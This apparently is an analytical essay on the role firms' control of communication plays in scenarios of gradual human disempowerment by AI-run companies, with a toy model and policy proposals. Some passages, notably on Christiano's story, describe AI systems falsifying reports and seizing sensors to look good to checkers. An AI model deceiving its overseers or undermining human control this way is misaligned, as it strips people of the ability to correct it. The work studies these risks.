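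Control of communication means firms' power over what people hear about them and what officials do about them. It could play any of four roles in the loss of control. As a driver, it would push the loss of control forward by itself, because influence would bring firms economic power, which would buy more influence. As a necessary condition, it would not drive the loss of control, but humans would stop the firms without it. As an accelerant, it would only hasten a loss that was coming anyway. As a symptom, it would result from the firms' economic dominance, so removing it would change very little.

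One way to test whether control of communication causes the loss of control is to remove every communication step from a version of the story, leave everything else unchanged, and ask whether humans still lose control.

| Version | Steps to delete | Do humans still lose control? |
|---|---|---|
| 1a and 1b (2021) | None | Yes |
| 1c (2021) | The reports that regulators demand | Yes, because a shutdown would still mean civil war |
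| 1d (2021) | Leaks, favourable news, gifts to homeowners, the disarmament deal | Probably, but later and against more opposition |
| Critch and Russell (2023) | The software's interest in good PR and social status | Yes |
| AI Safety Atlas (2025) | Safety washing and announced plans to relocate | Probably, since firms can leave without announcing it |
| Christiano's story (2021) | False reports from AI systems | No, because little of the plot remains |

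Version 1d, where DAOs run news sites, is the only production web story that would change much without control of communication. Without the leaks, the DAOs would have to win companies over with their bargaining software alone. They would probably succeed, since the deals are good for the companies, but perhaps not by day 150. Without the favourable articles, the officials who are already worried would have more public support, but they would still be short of time, because the DAOs start building defended facilities within six months.

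Removing the disarmament deal from the scenario looks more important, because governments would still have their nuclear weapons in the second year, but they would have to strike before the DAOs' factories began to multiply, while most people were delighted with their free houses. Each factory builds five more a day, so one could become more than 46,000 in six days, and the world has only about 12,000 nuclear warheads.

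The test has serious limits. It deletes what firms say, but people can be ignorant without anyone misleading them. Critch and Russell mention small amounts of lead in food, which can slowly damage mental health without anyone noticing the lead in any one meal. This can happen even if the grocer is honest. Version 1a has no publicity, yet people still learn too late what the companies are doing.

A bigger problem arises when either of two causes would be enough by itself. If two fallen trees block a road, clearing either one leaves the road blocked, and someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. In 1d, people are content because they have free houses and because the articles carry good news. The houses would keep them content without the articles, and the articles might do the same without the houses. Governments may act only if both are missing, so getting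 the same ending without the articles does not prove that the articles have no effect.

### The case for a symptom

Critch's theory of robust agent-agnostic processes, which continue no matter who carries out their steps, gives the best reason to call control of communication a symptom of the loss of control. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* treats outpacing human institutions as a task that any company or AI system could carry out.

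How a firm escapes control should matter as little as which firm does it. A firm could deceive an inspector, produce records faster than she can read them, move abroad, or become so useful that she no longer wants to stop it. A law that prevented deception would leave the other three methods available.

On this view, the firms that take over construction and farming will also take over the news, because they do all of this work faster and more cheaply. *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions a historical case that fits this view, in which the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Landowners dominated Parliament, but their control over policy did not protect them from a change in who produced the wealth.

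Humans could also lose control without anyone misleading them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine the future. Nobody designed that capacity, and no authority is in charge of it. People can lose it through a long series of delegations, many of them sensible for whoever makes them. A hospital might let software order its drugs, and a ministry might let software draft its budget. Both would save money, and neither would need a press campaign to persuade it.

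*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies the same idea to politics. In its scenario for around 2049, elections still take place, but representatives approve what algorithms recommend, and the real decisions are made earlier, inside systems that people cannot follow. Nobody suppresses critics, but they can't work out what to object to. Governments rush to help industries that visibly collapse and ignore the slow decline of human participation elsewhere. The scenario is speculation about a distant year, but it is coherent, and propaganda would add almost nothing to the loss of control it describes.

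Even accurate information may fail to stop the process. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people could still shut the automated economy down for a time, but they don't. This is partly because AI systems correctly forecast that if a country stopped before China did, it would become militarily irrelevant. Competition is enough to keep people going in this story, and the forecasts only help them see that pressure clearly.

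### Where that argument is weak

Every version depends on humans failing to act while they still can. In 1a, people understand the danger only after the companies' facilities have become too well defended, which implies that they could have stopped the companies earlier. In Critch and Russell's ending, a shutdown is still possible even then, though it would do terrible harm.

Critch can say that how humans miss their chance does not matter, because in his stories they always miss it. The stories do not show that humans must miss it in reality. His argument for that is that competition punishes anyone who pauses. If this pressure is overwhelming, people's beliefs about the companies make no difference, but if it is slightly too weak to stop people from acting, those beliefs could determine whether they miss their chance.

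His example of the walk to the restaurant is awkward for the "symptom" reading. If it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than one member's, then someone can stop this sort of process by changing what the group believes, and someone else can keep it going by controlling what the group hears. For example, a restaurant owner who wanted customers would have good reason to join the walk and keep talking about the food.

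A slow catastrophe is also harder to explain than a fast one. In 1d, governments have perhaps a year, and ordinary bureaucratic delay could use up most of it. In the slow versions, people watch for years as the companies take over, even though many of these people have votes, lawyers and their own AI advisers. Dependence and international rivalry may be enough to keep them from acting all that time. If not, control of communication is one of the few other possible explanations.

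### The case for a driver

Kulveit and his co-authors make the strongest general argument that influence contributes to the loss of control. They divide society into the economy, culture and the state, and argue that each has served people fairly well because it needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. One might expect the three to correct each other, since the state can regulate companies that misbehave and public opinion can turn against a state that does.

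Their fifth section explains why this may fail. Those with power in one system can use it to influence another, for good or ill. A state can use its economic power to protect workers or to rob them, and a company can use its money to inform the public or mislead it. The tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking.

An attempt to repair one system can weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People can still buy things, but they now depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes, so the economic problem has become a political one. Similarly, a state that protects people from AI propaganda by deciding what anyone may publish gains enormous power over how citizens see the world, including the state itself.

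Companies that profit from replacing people with AI have a reason to seek friendlier laws and public attitudes. Even without conspiring, they can spend more on lobbying and publicity as they grow richer, and friendlier laws then help them replace more people. Companies that invest heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites.

How much this loop matters depends on how much extra profit the influence brings in. Suppose, for illustration, that every extra $100 of profit leads to political influence worth another $30 in profit. The $30 then brings in $9, the $9 brings in $2.70, and the total settles at about $143. Influence makes the companies richer, but the growth it causes dies out, so it is an accelerant. If every $100 brought in $110, each round would be larger than the one before, and influence would be a driver. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives good reasons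 to think the loop exists but does not estimate the return.

Opposition could also lower the return as companies grow more powerful, which is close to Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Part of the loop needs no communication, so banning corporate lobbying would not affect it. According to the paper, politicians may favour economically powerful groups without any lobbying because they want their own regions to stay prosperous.

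Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, goes further and calls culture the entry point of the whole process. People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop having any effect. But culture shapes what they want, so they may not experience a gradual change in it as a loss. In Sahoo's account, a distorted culture leads to bad politics, bad politics to bad regulation of the economy, and bad regulation to faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. Sahoo concludes that boycotts, elections and public comments cannot be relied on, because they work only if people realise that something is wrong.

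A weakness of Sahoo's argument is that it is hard to think of a survey result that would count against it. If people complain about AI, they have noticed the problem, and if they do not, Sahoo can say that culture has already captured them. Sahoo also states that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the chapter cited is from 2014, too early to support much of that claim. In 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, so whatever AI had done to their culture, they were not content.

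Firms would not need to convince everybody either. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that must win a majority for the policy it prefers and can pay to shift public support. The elite does not know which policy it will want in future, so it benefits from a closely divided public, where a small shift in opinion can change the majority. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, opinion in the model polarises faster. Firms in the production web would have a simpler motive, since they would always prefer not to face a shutdown. But a divided public might suit them too, because disagreement would prevent a slowdown.

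*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also attributes AI's advantage to the amount of information it delivers in a conversation. If audiences cannot spot the false claims in all that material, accuracy will depend mainly on whoever builds and runs the persuasive software. An AI-run firm would build and run the software for its own messages. But the paper allows that strong AI persuasion might do good under the right conditions.

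Christiano's story is different because the AI systems' objective is to make things look good to the people checking. Without the falsehood, the AI systems would have no reason to seize the sensors. Control of information is therefore clearly a cause of the loss of control, but publicity has little to do with it. When a commenter asked why propaganda hadn't driven everyone mad, Christiano replied that people's own AI systems would screen most of what reached them. Lobbying is also a minor detail, since AI-assisted lobbyists push new policies on some regulators, but corruption or outdated rules do similar damage elsewhere.

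### How fast people become dependent

The disagreement is partly about timing, which a small model can clarify. The numbers below are invented for illustration and don't come from the works above.

Suppose that after *t* years the automated firms cause harm of 10*t*, and that stopping them would cause a loss of *K* × 2^(*t*/2), measured in the same units. The loss starts at *K* and doubles every two years as people come to depend on the firms. A share *m* of the harm is hidden, so people perceive only (1 − *m*) × 10*t*. They stop the firms if the harm they perceive is greater than the loss from stopping them.

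| Starting cost *K* | Share of harm hidden | When people would act |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | Between about year 1.2 and year 5.6 |
| 8 | 20% | Between year 2 and year 4 |
| 8 | 25% | Never |
| 12 | None | Never |

With *K* = 8, if the firms hide nothing, people have more than four years in which they would choose to stop them. Early on, the harm is too small to justify the disruption, and after year 5.6 people depend on the firms too much. Hiding a fifth of the harm cuts the period to two years, and hiding about a quarter eliminates it. With *K* = 12, there is no such period even if the firms publish everything.

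Harm grows steadily while the cost of stopping the firms compounds. The ratio of 10*t* to 2^(*t*/2) therefore peaks at about 10.6 after 2.9 years and then falls, so people act at some point only if *K* ÷ (1 − *m*) is below 10.6. For *K* = 8, the limit on the hidden share, *m*, is just under 25%.

In this model, secrecy and dependence can substitute for each other. If the cost of stopping the firms doubled every 1.5 years instead of every two, people would lose their chance with *K* = 8 even if nothing were hidden. Cutting the doubling time by a quarter has the same effect as hiding a quarter of the harm. With *K* = 12, people would get a chance if they knew about all the harm and the cost took about 2.3 years or longer to double.

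Firms could also influence the other side of the comparison, which is how much people expect a shutdown to cost. Convincing people that a shutdown would cost a third more than it really would has the same effect as hiding a quarter of the harm. Firms do something similar when they threaten to leave the country or pay for a study of the jobs a new rule would destroy. If the study is accurate, the firm has misled nobody, and the obstacle to action is society's dependence on the firms.

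Secrecy has a larger effect than the table suggests because real governments need time to act. If passing and enforcing a law takes three years of steady public support, the honest case with *K* = 8 leaves enough time, but the case with 20% hidden does not, because people would be willing to act for only two years.

The people in the model are also short-sighted, because they compare today's harm with today's cost. Someone who trusted a forecast would pay 12 at the start to prevent harm that reaches 60 by year six. So a believable warning about the future might help even where full honesty about the present does not. This is one reason to worry about the planted scare stories and false alarms that make people stop listening to warnings.

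The assumption that costs compound is open to challenge. Jedlička describes technological lock-in, in which sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate make past choices hard to reverse, often more than the technology's superiority does. His example is the width of railway tracks. Britain settled its "gauge war" with an act of Parliament in 1846, and the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War. Lock-in is a reason to expect costs to rise, but not a reason to expect them to double every two years. The American case also suggests that people can sometimes abandon many established systems at once, given a strong enough push.

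Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places, depending on their institutions. If so, whether control of communication causes the loss of control may vary by country. A country that kept its own farms and power stations could resemble the case with *K* = 8, where an honest press might save it. A small country that imported everything from automated firms could resemble the case with *K* = 12 within a few years of opening its markets.

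### What to do first

If control of communication is a driver or a necessary condition, the priority is to require labels on AI-written news and disclosure of lobbying and news site ownership before firms have the influence to block such rules. Sahoo goes further and proposes that new kinds of AI system with cultural influence should need permission before release. Assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, with guaranteed places for minority communities, would set the standards. Developers would have to prove that a new kind of system was safe and wait for a review, since the assemblies would meet in 18-month cycles.

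The warning in *Gradual Disempowerment* about shifting the burden from one system to another applies to that proposal. An assembly that can keep a system off the market has considerable power over what people read and watch, and companies or governments would try to capture it. Rules on ownership and lobbying are less risky because they add to what people know without giving anybody a veto over publication.

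If control of communication is a symptom, those rules would not address the main problem, and easing competitive pressure, as Critch proposes, should come first. Kulveit and his co-authors list measures such as human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue that pay for human participation in important industries. They expect most of these to be stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind less cautious ones.

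*Position* (2026) argues for a tax on the tokens that AI systems process, to be passed while governments still need their people. States that live on oil revenue have less reason to look after their citizens, and the same could become true of governments that live on taxes from AI. The paper's claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is badly overstated for the two Gulf states, whose governments share a good deal of their oil wealth. Those two states still illustrate the danger reasonably well, because their citizens have comfortable incomes but little say in government.

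If control of communication speeds up the loss of control without causing it, both disclosure and measures to reduce dependence are needed. Disclosure would delay the loss of control, but the delay would be valuable only if governments used it to reduce dependence, for instance by keeping some human-run suppliers in business.

These priorities are connected, because any law that eases competition has to get through a legislature, and the firms it would restrain will lobby against it. Rules on lobbying might therefore be worth having even if influence only speeds up the loss of control without causing it. They would also cost much less than slowing an economy down. My guess is that governments should pass them first. The risk is that a government will require labels on AI-written articles, announce that it has dealt with the problem, and let the dependence grow.

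### What to watch

Measures proposed in *Gradual Disempowerment* could in principle separate the roles of influence and economic control by showing which tends to come first. The paper suggests tracking how far AI takes part in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying and financial regulation. It also suggests measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount AI spends without supervision.

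Suppose the law requires a human buyer to approve large steel orders. If AI-run lobbying increases in 2030, the rule is repealed in 2031 and automated purchasing doubles by 2033, the lobbying looks like a cause of the loss of control. If automated purchasing doubles before the lobbying increases, the lobbying looks more like a result. The order of events is only a clue, because a firm may lobby now for a change it expects to exploit years later.

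Comparisons between countries would help test for the other roles. If countries with strict disclosure rules lose control at the same rate as the rest, disclosure does not matter much. If they lose control in the same way but several years later, influence is an accelerant. If influence is a necessary condition, the pattern would be clearest, with well-informed countries stopping the firms and badly informed ones failing to. However, countries with strict disclosure rules probably also have stronger courts and regulators, so a researcher could easily attribute the institutions' effects to the rules.

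Fossil fuels show how hard it can be to tell whether control of communication causes a loss of control. People have known for decades about the damage fossil fuels do and have kept using them, which suggests that dependence matters more than ignorance. But interference by oil companies may also have been enough on its own to keep them in use.

Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture, a weighted average of four scores. They measure who creates popular works, who decides what people see, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-generated culture is. With equal weights, a fall of 40 points in human authorship and a rise of 40 in diversity would leave the average unchanged. Sahoo would avoid this by starting a review whenever any score falls too far within a year. But none of the scores measures ownership. A news site owned by an AI-run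 cement company could employ human writers and editors, and would score well on the index.

AI's part in lobbying is similarly hard to measure. A human lobbyist who asks a chatbot to tidy a letter is using a tool, while software that decides which law to attack is exercising influence. Kulveit and his co-authors list how to distinguish helping people from displacing them as an open research question. A count of AI-written letters would mix the two, so a useful record would have to include who chose the target and who could have called off the campaign.

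American lobbying disclosures do not record AI-run influence, because the law is built around human lobbyists. To find out whether such influence was driving the loss of control, a legislature would have to require companies to report it, starting while most companies still had human managers, to provide a baseline for later figures.
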